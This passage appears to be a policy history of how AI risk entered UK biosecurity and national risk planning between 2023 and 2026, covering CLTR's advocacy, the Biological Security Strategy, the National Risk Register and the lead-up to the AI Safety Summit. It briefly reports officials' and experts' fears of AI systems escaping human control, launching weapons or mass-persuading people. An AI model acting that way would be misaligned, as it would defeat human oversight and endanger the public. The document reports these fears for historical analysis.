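| Biosurveillance that can spot unknown pathogens | A national network, with metagenomic sequencing to follow | Adopted | Bostrom; many respondents |
| Screening of DNA orders, with regulation if necessary | Measures that "could include incentivising" screening | Softened | Bostrom; respondents worried about access to DNA synthesis |
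| A liaison officer between biologists and the security services | Nothing | Absent | Bostrom, in 2020 |
| An implementation plan | Lists of short-, medium- and long-term tasks, mostly without dates | Softened | Respondents who wanted clear goals and timelines |

This result is less impressive than it looks for CLTR, a think tank with a handful of biosecurity staff, because nearly every successful request had other supporters. Covid had also given ministers strong reasons of their own to put someone in charge and rehearse for the next pandemic, and the government would probably have appointed a lead minister without CLTR.

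The Leadership Council is a stronger sign of the advisers' influence, because it was a specific, named idea. Rose and colleagues traced it to evidence that one of their organisations gave to a parliamentary inquiry in 2019, before either Bostrom's submission or *Future Proof*. But the government gave the council a more commercial purpose, which was to agree "proportionate" precautions with industry and help keep their cost down for small firms.

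Rose and colleagues were "especially delighted" to see the outside advisory board, which they described as an external audit function in line with the three lines of defence model. But Ord's auditors would have worked outside government, whereas the strategy has the departments' own chief scientific advisers convene the board. The board can offer challenge and advice but has no stated power to inspect anything. In the two implementation reports that followed, the government listed a subgroup of those chief scientific advisers among its achievements but did not mention the outside board.

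The announcement's headline item was the Biothreats Radar. The advisers did not claim credit for it, and Rose and colleagues listed it separately among commitments they welcomed. The Radar brings together disease data from departments, expert committees and public sources. Analysts and outside experts check the information, and a worsening threat triggers a review that ends with recommendations to ministers. The National Situation Centre, a Cabinet Office team that dates from the pandemic, released a first version in May 2025. By July 2026 fourteen departments and agencies were using the Radar, and it had been used during a real hantavirus outbreak.

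Progress on DNA screening was slower. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can check who a customer is and compare the ordered sequence with those of dangerous organisms. In the strategy, the government accepted that someone could use DNA synthesis to build a new pathogen, but it promised only to discuss what to do. Rose and colleagues asked ministers to commit formally to pursuing regulation of companies that sell DNA and makers of the desktop machines that print it.

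The government later published voluntary guidance, as the renamed Leadership Council had recommended. In July 2025 ministers were keeping open the option of making it law, and a year later, five years after *Future Proof* was published, they still had not decided. Creating a committee or job title is inexpensive and uncontroversial, whereas a screening law would impose costs on an industry that ministers wanted to grow. That may explain the difference between the rows of the table better than the quality of anyone's advice does.

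### The £1.5 billion

The UK Government press release for the strategy described "unprecedented investment of more than £1.5 billion per year", but later said that spending was "now" above that level, which sounds like a total of existing budgets. The strategy itself does not include the figure.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) was also unsure whether the funding was new. In its launch note, *Publication of the refreshed Biological Security Strategy*, it reported that a £1.5 billion annual investment accompanied the strategy. Within a few days, Rose and colleagues commended the government for allocating the money but added that it was "not clear whether this is newly allocated funding". The technology news site The Stack (2023) took the whole amount to be for the Biothreats Radar, though that would be a very large sum for a dashboard.

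The total probably included some new money, but ministers did not show how much. Government spending on vaccine research, animal health and disease surveillance long predated the strategy and could easily account for much of the total. According to the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025), officials assessed all biosecurity spending in detail only after publication. The report also specifically identifies £15 million from a cross-government security fund to bring new biosecurity technology into use.

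Whatever its origin, £1.5 billion a year was small compared with the damage it was meant to prevent. The government put the lifetime cost of its Covid measures at £376 billion, enough to pay for the programme for about 250 years. Paul Blakeley of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, made a similar comparison in comments to The Stack. The advisers had made this insurance argument in 2021, and in June 2023 they were applying it only to biology.

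### How the strategy treats AI

The Biological Security Strategy presents AI mostly as a benefit to British industry. Dowden's foreword does not mention it. Early on, the strategy describes the country's "vibrant" AI sector as a source of better vaccines, tests and detection systems. It also reports that companies built around AI drug discovery had 18 products in clinical trials, up from none in 2020. This figure appears in a list of facts under the heading "The Risks", between the cost of Covid and the laboratory re-creation of horsepox.

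Both passages cite the *State of AI Report 2022*, by Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth, as evidence of AI's commercial promise. Six days after the Biological Security Strategy came out, Hogarth became chair of the government's new AI taskforce.

The longest passage on AI is a case study of AlphaFold, the London company DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. DeepMind made the system freely available, along with a database of over 200 million predicted structures. Officials praised AlphaFold for helping researchers study drug-resistant bacteria and find new medicines. They noted that, before releasing it, DeepMind had consulted more than 30 experts, some of them in biosecurity, on how to maximise the benefits and minimise the risks. They did not say what the risks might be or suggest that other developers do the same.

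AI risk comes up under Outcome 5, on "responsible innovation", where officials warned of "new, potentially extreme risks" from advancing technology. Their first two reasons were that more people could do dangerous research cheaply and that DNA synthesis was improving, neither of which concerned AI. They then added one sentence about AI, stating that biology's convergence with robotics, machine learning and AI had made automated laboratory work possible and created a "new cyberbiosecurity risk".

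Cyberbiosecurity covers weaknesses where biology meets computer systems. In a typical example, a hacker takes remote control of an automated production line and changes what it makes. The Stack reported that some researchers stretch the term to include careless use of AI in biology. But this is quite different from the fear that became prominent later in 2023, that chatbots and protein-design tools might help people make pathogens. The two papers that officials cited for the sentence date from 2018 and 2019, well before ChatGPT.

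The priorities that follow under Outcome 5 include no action on AI. They are the Leadership Council, research guidance, checks by funding bodies and possible DNA screening. Elsewhere, the strategy attributes the risk of deliberate misuse to the spread of information online and the growing number of skilled researchers. It does not mention chatbots there, though they can find and explain that information. Under Outcome 6, officials promised to update the rules against biological weapons to cover "new routes" to making them, again without naming AI.

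Outcomes 10 to 15 of the strategy cover diagnostic tests, microbial forensics, international outbreaks, response plans, vaccines and decontamination. Machine learning appears once in these outcomes, under Outcome 14, as an opportunity for new drugs and vaccines. A later chapter on the science base lists AI among Britain's research strengths and among the skills that biosecurity teams need.

Officials could easily have added a sentence about language models to the strategy. They may have written its text on AI before ChatGPT came out, since they had expected to publish in autumn 2022, but they kept updating other parts. The strategy takes account of the creation of DSIT in February 2023, the start of building work on Moderna's vaccine centre in April and a global health plan from May. Sunak met the heads of three leading AI companies that same month.

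A more likely explanation is that separate teams were involved, with the Cabinet Office writing about biology while No 10 and DSIT were busy with AI. But this explains only part of the omission, because DSIT also led on Outcome 5, the one outcome in the Biological Security Strategy with a warning about AI. Outcome 5 did not mention the government's new AI taskforce, even though DSIT was responsible for both.

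### What the advisers said about AI

The advisers had considered the link between AI and biological risk. Earlier in 2023, Sophie Rose of CLTR warned that machine learning "may eventually facilitate the identification of novel, more deadly pathogens and toxins", according to The Stack. She was describing specialised biological tools, and "eventually" suggests she did not think the danger was immediate. In the same statement, she treated DNA synthesis as an existing problem.

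A few months later, Rose was lead author of a joint response to the strategy. She and her five co-authors asked for steady funding, measurable targets by September 2023, a clearer route to regulation, access to a wider range of experts, and more research on measures other than drugs and vaccines. They mentioned AI once, in brackets, as an example of how quickly technology was changing, and did not object that the government had written only one sentence about AI's risks. Two of the six worked on biosecurity at CLTR, and nobody from its AI team signed.

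There may have been good reasons for this. A response to a published strategy tends to follow the contents of that strategy, and the authors had years invested in DNA screening, which was close to success. Screening would also help against some AI misuse, since a person who designs a virus on a computer still has to obtain the DNA. (It would not be a complete answer. Software that looks for known pathogens might miss a design unlike anything in its database.)

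Still, the response is some evidence against the view that biosecurity advisers put AI on the security agenda. They had a sympathetic audience and a document about catastrophic biological threats, and ministers were talking about AI safety that week, but they asked for other things. CLTR published its paper on AI and biological weapons only in October, two weeks before the summit.

### AI in the implementation reports

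The Tony Blair Institute called the strategy world-leading in *A New National Purpose*, written after Labour came to power in July 2024, but judged that delivery in the first year had been slower than expected. The government had presented a protein AI as a success story at least a year earlier, but the institute warned that AI tools for protein design could also help make engineered viruses deadlier or easier to spread.

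The first implementation report, published on 8 July 2025, treated AI quite differently from the strategy. Under Outcome 5, the UK Government listed among its achievements a "standing capability to evaluate how advanced AI could assist chemical and biological misuse". It had also worked with AI companies on their thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a company takes extra precautions.

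Ministers had promised neither of these things in the 2023 strategy. The footnote cites the AI Security Institute (AISI), as the taskforce is now called. Another part of government had built the testing team for its own purposes, and the officials who wrote the implementation report counted its work towards the biosecurity strategy. They had reason to, since the work was relevant to biological misuse, but it clearly came into the biosecurity programme from AI policy elsewhere in government.

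The Leadership Council, which became the Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel, provided a second, smaller route. DSIT set it up in 2023 with members from industry, universities and think tanks, and it had met six times by July 2025. The panel helped DSIT choose five priorities for responsible innovation, one of which was the convergence of engineering biology with technologies such as AI and automation. This came from the biosecurity strategy and from an idea the advisers had promoted since 2019. The report does not show whether panel members raised AI themselves or officials brought it to them after the summit.

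AI was far more prominent a year later in the second implementation report, the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026). In the foreword, the minister promised faster work on defences against "AI-assisted biological threats". Officials warned that technology was developing faster than policy could adapt, and that it gave hostile actors new opportunities to pursue biological weapons. They also cited more examples of AI's benefits, including software that predicts which strains of bird flu might jump to people and a vaccine that a Cambridge team had designed entirely with AI.

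Some of the measures were specific:

- The AI Security Institute published its first *Frontier Trends Report* in December 2025, and the government listed it under Outcome 5. A second edition, with further assessments of what AI models can do in biology, was due within a year.
- British officials presented a paper on AI risks to the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons.
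- Ministers announced £115 million for defences against threats from AI. Part of it was for using AI to improve biosecurity and part for dealing with autonomous AI agents, and the report gives no breakdown.
- The government promised to look at options for a law to reduce the risks from "AI-enabled biological capabilities".

The last of these was potentially the most far-reaching. In 2023 officials had not named any measures against AI misuse in biology, but three years later they were considering legislation. However, Keir Starmer's government promised only to examine options "as soon as parliamentary time allows", and it left office later in 2026.

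The older parts of the programme had also progressed. Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history, tested how thousands of people would respond to an invented virus. Eighteen NHS sites were building metagenomic services that identified the cause of severe respiratory illness in seven hours on average, instead of two or three days. The advisers had asked for this work before ChatGPT was released, and it had little to do with AI.

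### Which way AI travelled

The dates suggest that AI entered the biosecurity programme through the government's AI work, and only after the strategy was published. The summit was only part of the reason. The taskforce was already two months old when the strategy appeared, so the testing work began before Bletchley, although the summit made the team permanent. AI models also became much more capable between 2023 and 2026, and biosecurity officials would have had to pay attention to them even without the summit.

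One strand of the government's thinking about AI started on the biosecurity side. In the 2026 report, officials warned about attackers who corrupt the biological data used to train AI or tamper with the machines in automated laboratories. This is recognisably what the 2023 strategy called "cyberbiosecurity". This concern did not come from the summit, but it did little to make AI a priority while it was on its own.

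The public record is incomplete. Officials noted in both implementation reports that they could not disclose some of their work for security reasons, and CLTR may have raised AI at the roundtables or directly with No 10. A classified assessment could have linked AI to biological weapons well before June 2023. If one did, the assessors either failed to persuade the public strategy's drafters to include the link or agreed with them to leave it out, even as the prime minister was inviting other governments to a summit on AI.

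## Artificial intelligence in the 2023 National Risk Register

The Cabinet Office published the *National Risk Register* (2023) on 3 August, seven weeks after the Biological Security Strategy came out. This edition of the register was the first based directly on the classified National Security Risk Assessment, and it left out only a small amount of sensitive material, so it gave outsiders their best view so far of that assessment. It describes 89 acute risks, including terrorist attacks, power cuts and a beetle that kills ash trees, but none of them is an AI risk.

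Timing partly explains why AI is not on the register's list of emergencies. Officials finished the classified assessment in autumn 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They must have written the register's main passage on AI much later, because it mentions the AI summit, which the government announced in June 2023. But by autumn 2022 CLTR and its Oxford and Cambridge colleagues had been asking ministers to plan for extreme AI risks for over a year. Unless officials kept an AI scenario secret, that campaign had not put AI on the list.

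### A foreword, a paragraph and a box

AI comes up in three places in the register, which is about 190 pages long. In the foreword, Oliver Dowden wrote that technologies such as AI were bringing "opportunities, but also a number of risks". In a short section on chronic, or long-running, risks, officials wrote that AI was "another risk being examined by the government", with implications "spanning chronic and acute risks". They said it could, for example, spread more misinformation and disinformation or, "if handled improperly, reduce economic competitiveness".

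The third passage is a three-paragraph box. It begins with the benefits of AI, such as faster drug development, then mentions "a range of potential risks" without naming any. The rest mostly lists what the government was already doing: the taskforce, the summit, the 2021 National AI Strategy and a promised central team to monitor AI risks. None of the three passages mentions biological weapons.

### Two opposite headlines

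Journalists drew contradictory conclusions from this. Tech Monitor (2023) reported that AI had appeared in the register for the first time. OODA Loop (2023) said the UK had "officially classed" AI as a security threat, and Digital Watch's *UK officially labels AI as chronic risk* (2023) made a similar claim. But *Climate change dropped from government risk register* (Owen, 2023) reported that AI was one of several chronic risks the government had removed from the register.

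The register's layout supports both readings. Officials put the AI box beside others on climate change, antibiotic resistance and organised crime under the heading of chronic risks, which suggested that AI had joined the list. However, they introduced the four boxes as examples of chronic risks "previously found in the NRR", and explained that such risks no longer had full entries. Taken literally, this meant that AI had lost its place. The description fits organised crime, which had an entry in 2020, but it doesn't fit AI if Tech Monitor was right that AI was new to the register.

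The most accurate report was Global Government Forum's *UK government risk register sets out 89 serious threats to national security* (2023), which counted 89 specific risks and, separately, four chronic risks, including AI. Saying that AI was "classed as a chronic risk" is still slightly overstated, because officials had written that its effects were partly acute. They had named AI as a risk but had not yet assessed it.

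### Pandemics, biological attacks and AI

The difference is obvious beside the two entries closest to CLTR's biosecurity work.

| | Pandemic | Larger-scale chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case scenario | Half the population falls ill, 1.34 million people need hospital treatment and up to 840,000 die | For biology, a widespread release of an agent with catastrophic effects | None |
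| Likelihood | 5–25% within five years | 1–5% within two years | None |
| Impact score | 5 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 | None |
| What responders would need | Disease surveillance, testing, protective equipment, new vaccines, plans for excess deaths | Decontamination, specialist medical treatment | None |

The scores for the biological attack are averages across several scenarios, which officials grouped to protect sensitive information. The public therefore cannot tell how likely officials thought a biological attack was on its own. The scenario starts when someone releases the agent and leaves out how the attackers made or obtained it, which is the stage at which AI might help them.

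Emergency planners can use the pandemic entry to estimate local effects and compare them with the supply of hospital beds and mortuary space. In a county of a million people, the scenario implies about 500,000 illnesses, 20,000 hospital admissions and 12,500 deaths. Local resilience forums, which bring together emergency services and councils, write their own risk registers for this purpose. They could not have made similar estimates from the AI box.

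It also affected who was responsible. Every risk in the classified assessment has a department or agency that must score it by writing a worst-case scenario and estimating how likely it is. No department had to do this for AI, although DSIT was in charge of AI policy and had promised to set up the central monitoring team.

The omission mattered less for the emergency services than for prevention, because the government plans for the common consequences of disasters, whatever their cause. If a criminal used AI to black out the electricity grid, responders would use the plan for a power failure, and if someone used it to make a contagious virus, they would use the pandemic plan. For prevention, the likelihood of each attack mattered more. If AI was making attacks easier, the likelihoods in the table were too low, and nobody was clearly responsible for working out by how much.

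### Why chronic risks left the register

The decision to separate chronic risks had little to do with AI. In January 2021, the Cabinet Office asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review its methods. Local planners had found it confusing to have slow problems mixed in with emergencies, according to the academy's *Building resilience*, and the academy recommended a "separate but linked process" for chronic risks. Officials took chronic risks out of the 2022 assessment. In March 2023, the government confirmed in the Integrated Review Refresh that it was setting up the new process.

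In its *Response to the 'Integrated Review Refresh 2023'* (2023), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) pointed out that an extreme risk can also be acute, so a list of chronic risks might not be the right place for it. The Refresh had also dropped the 2021 review's wording on "low-probability, catastrophic-impact" threats, although CLTR had told a parliamentary inquiry only a few months earlier that the updated review should keep its focus on extreme risks (Centre for Long-Term Resilience, 2022).

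CLTR also complained that the Refresh consistently presented AI as an opportunity for innovation. In March 2023 it asked ministers to recognise AI as a risk too, especially for disinformation, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. None of these examples was biological, although CLTR had a biosecurity team. Its criticism of the Refresh's emphasis was broadly right, although according to the Cabinet Office's account in the register, the Refresh had noted that many of Britain's strategic strengths, including AI, also made it vulnerable.

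### From two years to five

CLTR's supporters credit it with lengthening the period that the national risk assessment covers. Officials used to estimate the chance that each event would happen within two years. Since 2022 they have used five years for accidents, natural hazards and disease. A longer period raises the estimated chance of a rare event, which gives departments more reason to prepare for it.

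The government confirmed the change in its documents but credited other people. In the register, the Cabinet Office named two outside influences on its new methods: the engineers' review and the House of Lords inquiry into extreme risks. In December 2021, the Lords committee had proposed a horizon of exactly five years, with a further 15-year assessment for chronic and unlikely risks. CLTR's Angus Mercer and his two co-authors asked for a longer horizon two months later.

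CLTR's allies had a chance to influence the Lords through Ord's evidence and the two committee members who had endorsed *Future Proof*. But the committee received 99 written submissions and heard 85 witnesses, according to CSIC (2022), a Cambridge engineering centre. One witness was Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser. A committee member quoted his warning: "If you take a two year outlook, you get the wrong answer" (Hansard, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, 2023). The Cabinet Office would have found it hard to ignore such a senior adviser.

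The Cabinet Office wrote in its *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) that several hundred people had contributed to its review and that it had already identified many of the improvements the Lords proposed. The University of Sheffield announced in *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review* (2023) that findings from the engineers' review, which one of its researchers had led, had fed into the new register. CLTR was probably one of many advocates of a change that most specialists already wanted.

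The longer horizon made almost no difference to how officials assessed AI risk. They kept the two-year period for malicious risks, including biological attacks with or without AI. They could not apply the five-year horizon to AI itself because they had not scored it.

A five-year horizon would be short for advanced AI. In the same Lords debate in January 2023, the member who quoted Vallance named artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, as a long-term risk for which planning was inadequate. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether the government would look beyond five years. The minister, Baroness Neville-Rolfe, agreed that "the main focus is on the next five years" and offered to discuss it with him later, according to Hansard's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023).

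### CLTR's two responses

As it had for the biosecurity strategy in June, the government included a friendly comment from CLTR in its announcement (reproduced in Security World Market, 2023). James Ginns, CLTR's head of risk management policy, who had given evidence on national resilience to a parliamentary committee that March, welcomed the greater openness and looked forward to helping officials assess chronic risks, "especially in AI and biosecurity". He mentioned AI and biosecurity together but did not claim that one made the other worse.

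The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) was more critical on its own website. Its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023) praised the register's longer time horizon, without claiming credit for it, and the increase from 38 risks in the previous edition to 89. It then listed ten things to improve.

CLTR's first objection was that AI was missing from the register's acute risks, although it could make accidents, cyberattacks and disinformation worse. Its second objection was about biosecurity. The government said it had learned from Covid and made its pandemic scenario more general, but CLTR traced the scenario's hospitalisation and death rates to a 2011 influenza plan. It also quoted government modellers, who had warned in 2018 that a pandemic could kill more than 2.5% of those infected.

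Several of the other requests came from CLTR's risk management work. CLTR wanted officials to name the department or team responsible for each risk in the public register, set deadlines for reducing the risk and explain how anyone would check that this had been done. It asked them to judge how vulnerable the country was to each event as well as how likely the event was. It also wanted them to assess chronic risks over 15 to 25 years.

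CLTR also wanted officials to consider disasters that happen together. Its example was an attack on a NATO member at the same time as cyberattacks on Britain's electricity and telephone networks and the release of a biological agent in London. CLTR did not mention AI in this example, although AI could plausibly help with both the cyberattacks and the biological agent. As in March, it argued that AI was a national security risk without using its biosecurity expertise.

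### "Barely mentioned"

The Labour MP Darren Jones made a similar complaint on the day the register came out, writing on Twitter that AI was "barely mentioned" and that ministers "don't know what to do" about it. Tech Monitor reported that Jones called on Rishi Sunak to set up an AI sub-committee of the National Security Council and wanted the G7 countries to work with technology companies to speed up investment in AI safety.

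He was right about the register, but his second criticism was less fair. The government had an AI taskforce and was organising a summit, and a document for emergency planners is a poor guide to the prime minister's priorities. Still, his proposed sub-committee would have addressed a real weakness by giving senior ministers from several departments regular responsibility for AI as a security problem, which a two-day summit could not do.

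### The 2025 Chronic Risks Analysis

The tone had changed by December 2023, after Bletchley. In an update on national resilience that month, the UK Government (2023) listed "early examples of artificial intelligence being misused" among the year's dangers, along with Russian aggression and cyberattacks. Dowden told Parliament that the analysis from the new process for chronic risks would come out "next year" (UK Government, 2023), but it did not appear until July 2025, when Labour was in power.

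In spring 2024, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) reported that its AI and biosecurity specialists had contributed to six commentaries on draft chronic risk assessments, which it sent to the Cabinet Office. This is the clearest case of the two teams working together on a national risk document, though it came after the summit. CLTR did not publish the commentaries or name the six risks. The government's chief scientific adviser thanked outside experts in her foreword but did not name them, so only CLTR's account connects it to the published assessments.

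The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 risks, and AI now has a full four-page entry. Officials concentrated on frontier AI and discussed biased decisions, fraud, child abuse images, cyberattacks, job losses and an international arms race. They still gave no likelihoods or impact scores, because they thought such estimates worked badly for slow, complex problems, and described possible futures instead. Officials called the whole document a "snapshot in time". They listed the AI Security Institute among the measures against AI risk, but cautioned that their examples might not reflect current policy.

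Biological weapons appear in the AI entry only on its last page, in a diagram of how AI could affect other risks. One line leads to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, with the note "Frontier AI may be used to design bioweapons". Two years earlier, officials had scored the risk of such attacks and written a few lines about AI without connecting the two. This time they made the connection but did not estimate how much more likely AI made an attack.

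The government also kept the two documents separate, using the register for acute risks and the new analysis for chronic ones. A speaker in a July 2026 debate on defence readiness, recorded by Westminster Brief, still referred to them separately and called the chronic risks "slow-burn threats".

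## How AI risk reached the Prime Minister in spring 2023

Rishi Sunak's government announced the AI Safety Summit on 7 June 2023, five days before it published the Biological Security Strategy and eight weeks before it published the National Risk Register. Neither document treated AI as an emergency, so the prime minister's urgency came from elsewhere. Only ten weeks before the announcement, his government had published a white paper (a formal statement of policy) mainly about encouraging the AI industry. Most of the evidence about those weeks comes from official statements, press reports and people who were in or near Downing Street.

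### Light regulation in March

The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, published on 29 March 2023, set out five principles for AI, including safety and fairness, and left existing regulators to apply them. Ministers planned no new law at first because they thought rushing into one would burden businesses. They also thought it "premature" to act specifically on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, presented Brexit as an advantage because it left Britain free to write rules that would make it an "AI superpower".

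In mid-March the government accepted in full the advice of Sir Patrick Vallance, its outgoing chief scientific adviser, who favoured a "light touch" on new technologies, according to Computer Weekly. Vallance had also wanted the national risk assessment to look further ahead, which suggests that people could worry about catastrophes and still want few rules for AI.

In the white paper, ministers promised a central team to assess AI risks across the economy, including unlikely but very damaging ones such as "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence or AI biosecurity risks". Officials working on AI had therefore linked it to biology more than two months before their colleagues published a Biological Security Strategy that left out the link.

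This is the kind of phrase a biosecurity adviser might have suggested, but ministers gave no source for it. By then the idea had also spread beyond biosecurity specialists. OpenAI released GPT-4, a more powerful successor to the first ChatGPT model, on 14 March, and discussed biological and chemical weapons in its safety documentation. CLTR's comments on AI that month, in its response to the Integrated Review Refresh, included no biological examples.

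### De Zoete and the AI companies

Some people in Downing Street were already worried about AI. *The silent coup*, a New Statesman investigation (Dunn, 2026), traces much of the concern to Henry de Zoete, who joined No 10 in 2022. He had worked on the Brexit campaign and, in Silicon Valley, with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. De Zoete told Simon Case, the country's most senior civil servant, that executives from OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had recently briefed American officials at the White House. The executives had admitted they could not fully explain their models' behaviour or judge how dangerous it might be. De Zoete arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing. In early 2023 Altman met Sunak and played him a convincing fake of the prime minister's voice.

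Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, also briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI threatened human existence. Dunn does not give the month. The briefing may have helped to change the prime minister's mind if it came after the white paper, but if it came before, Hassabis's warning did little to change the paper.

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists who developed the methods behind modern AI, also warned the government. Soon after ChatGPT's release, he spoke to Alex Burghart, a Cabinet Office minister, about superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. A former official told Dunn that the government had at first feared chatbots getting out of control and launching nuclear weapons. Hinton took that seriously but was more worried about persuasion. According to someone at the meeting, he said Donald Trump had sent a mob to the Capitol "just from tweeting", and asked what a superintelligence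 could get people to do.

Dunn's sources remembered warnings about nuclear weapons, persuasion and models that their makers did not understand. In the published article, none of them mentioned biological misuse or a biosecurity adviser. That is a real gap, but private briefings leave few traces, and Dunn was writing three years later about the power of technology companies, so the article could easily have left out a think tank's memo to a middle-ranking official. Some of the memories are also unreliable. One source said that the Office for AI had published "nothing" in 2023, although it had jointly produced the March white paper.

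### The pause letter, Hogarth's essay and £100 million

A week after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Stuart Russell, co-author of the most widely used AI textbook. They warned of an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that nobody could "understand, predict or reliably control" (quoted in LBC, *AI pioneer warns Government offering little defence against threat of technology*, 2023). The quoted passages are about losing control of AI rather than someone using it to make a pathogen.

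Russell told The Times in May that the Foreign Office had reached a similar view before the white paper came out. He said it had "talked to a lot of people" and concluded that loss of control was a plausible and extremely serious outcome, but that the government had then responded with a policy of "Nothing to see here". Russell was in a good position to know, because the government had asked him to work with it earlier that year, though he was also campaigning for a tougher policy. He did not name the people the Foreign Office consulted. They could have included staff from CLTR or its partner centres at Oxford and Cambridge, but there is no evidence that they did.

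On 13 April Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups, published an essay in the *Financial Times* headlined "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". Two months later the government made him chair of its AI taskforce. His appointment suggests that No 10 was comfortable with a public critic of the race between AI companies. The evidence that the essay changed Sunak's mind is weaker, and Dunn does not mention it when explaining how the prime minister became concerned.

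Ministers had announced the taskforce in the Integrated Review Refresh a month before the essay appeared, so the essay cannot have given them the idea either. They said in the white paper that its purpose was to build British capability in foundation models and secure the benefits. On 24 April they gave it an initial £100 million.

The government modelled the taskforce on its Covid vaccine unit, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). Here the pandemic influenced AI policy as a lesson in how to run a project. The vaccine unit had shown that a small, well-funded team with an outside leader could move faster than an ordinary department. Ministers had seen this for themselves, so they did not need a biosecurity specialist to point it out.

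### The meeting on 24 May

A month later Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in Downing Street. Their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists the risks they discussed as "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The statement does not mention biological weapons, though they would fit under national security. The company heads agreed to work with the taskforce, which now had the job of improving AI safety as well as British capability.

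According to TIME, which cited two people with knowledge of the meeting, Sunak surprised his visitors after some polite talk about the economy by saying he wanted to discuss the risks of AI. He asked why they had signed a declaration that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war. He also invited them to a summit in November and got each of them to agree to let the taskforce test new models before release.

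The dates do not quite fit, since the declaration came out on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak may have heard about it in advance, as the organisers collected signatures before publishing it, or the two sources may have confused this conversation with a later one. A second private meeting of the same group is unlikely, because ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025), a letter from the committee that vets former ministers' jobs, records that Sunak met Anthropic once, at a roundtable in May 2023, though he may also have come across its staff at large events.

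If TIME is right about the invitation, Sunak had decided to hold a summit at least two weeks before he announced it. The joint statement does not mention a summit, but it describes Britain as "well placed to lead" international discussions on AI safety.

### The extinction statement and Washington

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had organised the one-sentence declaration. Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, reported that more than 350 scientists and industry leaders had signed it. They wanted governments to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war".

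CLTR had been grouping AI with pandemics for two years, but never with the heads of the three leading AI companies as co-signatories. The signatories used pandemics to show how serious the danger from AI was, and did not claim that AI would help cause one. Sunak could therefore have picked up the comparison from the AI companies without any contact with pandemic specialists. The comparison also did not explain how AI might kill people, so biological misuse was only one of several possibilities.

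On 31 May, Hayward was still calling the government "keenly light touch". Ministers announced the summit a week later. On 8 June, Sunak said alongside President Biden at the White House that Britain and America were "the world's foremost democratic AI powers" and had agreed to work together on AI safety. ITPro Today reported that he presented the summit as a way for world leaders to benefit from AI while limiting its risks.

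On 12 June, the day his deputy launched the Biological Security Strategy, Sunak spoke about AI at a technology conference in London. He said that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us" about dangers including "the most extreme risks of all", and announced the deal on access to new models. Hayward (2023), in *Is the government's approach to AI hardening?*, placed this more cautious tone in the context of months of apocalyptic warnings from scientists and public panic about ChatGPT.

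Sunak had not abandoned light regulation, though. *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* (Gill, 2023), a comment for the Institute for Government, a think tank, describes him as still reluctant in October to decide early on how to regulate AI. He had added government testing and an international meeting to the March policy and kept the rest.

### Matt Clifford's part

Matt Clifford, the investor who had interviewed CLTR's founders on his podcast in 2021, is the most obvious person to have taken their argument to No 10. He advised Sunak on AI and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government funder of ambitious research. He and Jonathan Black, a civil servant on leave, later became the prime minister's two representatives for the summit.

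But Clifford started his summit job too late to have influenced the decision in that role. On 8 November he told MPs that he had arrived in the science department ten weeks before, around the end of August. Any earlier influence must have come through his informal advice, and there is little public record of that.

Clifford explained Sunak's thinking in the same hearing (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million training GPT-4, and companies would release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much. More spending generally made models more capable, but nobody could predict what the new ones would be able to do. They would also be available to almost anyone, including people who "may wish us harm". By Clifford's account, Sunak wanted a summit before these models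 arrived.

Clifford gave biological attacks as an example of that harm. Testers would want to know whether a model could help someone plan such an attack from start to finish. He argued that AI companies could not check this properly by themselves because they lacked the government's knowledge of the most extreme biological and cyber threats. He thought the risk from existing models was fairly low.

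He gave this evidence a week after a summit that had discussed biological misuse, so it does not by itself show that anyone had that risk in mind in the spring. But in a TalkTV interview in early June, around the time the summit was announced, Clifford had already named biological weapons and cyberattacks as dangers that could arise within about two years. So at least one of Sunak's advisers was publicly citing biological misuse as a reason for concern when the government called the summit.

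CLTR's founders could have given Clifford this idea, since they had discussed biosecurity with him at length in 2021. He also had good contacts in the AI industry. According to Clarke's *Matt Clifford* (2025), the American investor Reid Hoffman offered to show him "something cool" after a board meeting of Clifford's company in summer 2022. Hoffman was then on the board of OpenAI, which finished GPT-4 that summer. Before the summit, the campaign group The Citizens (2023) pointed out that Hassabis and his DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had invested in Clifford's company in 2017.

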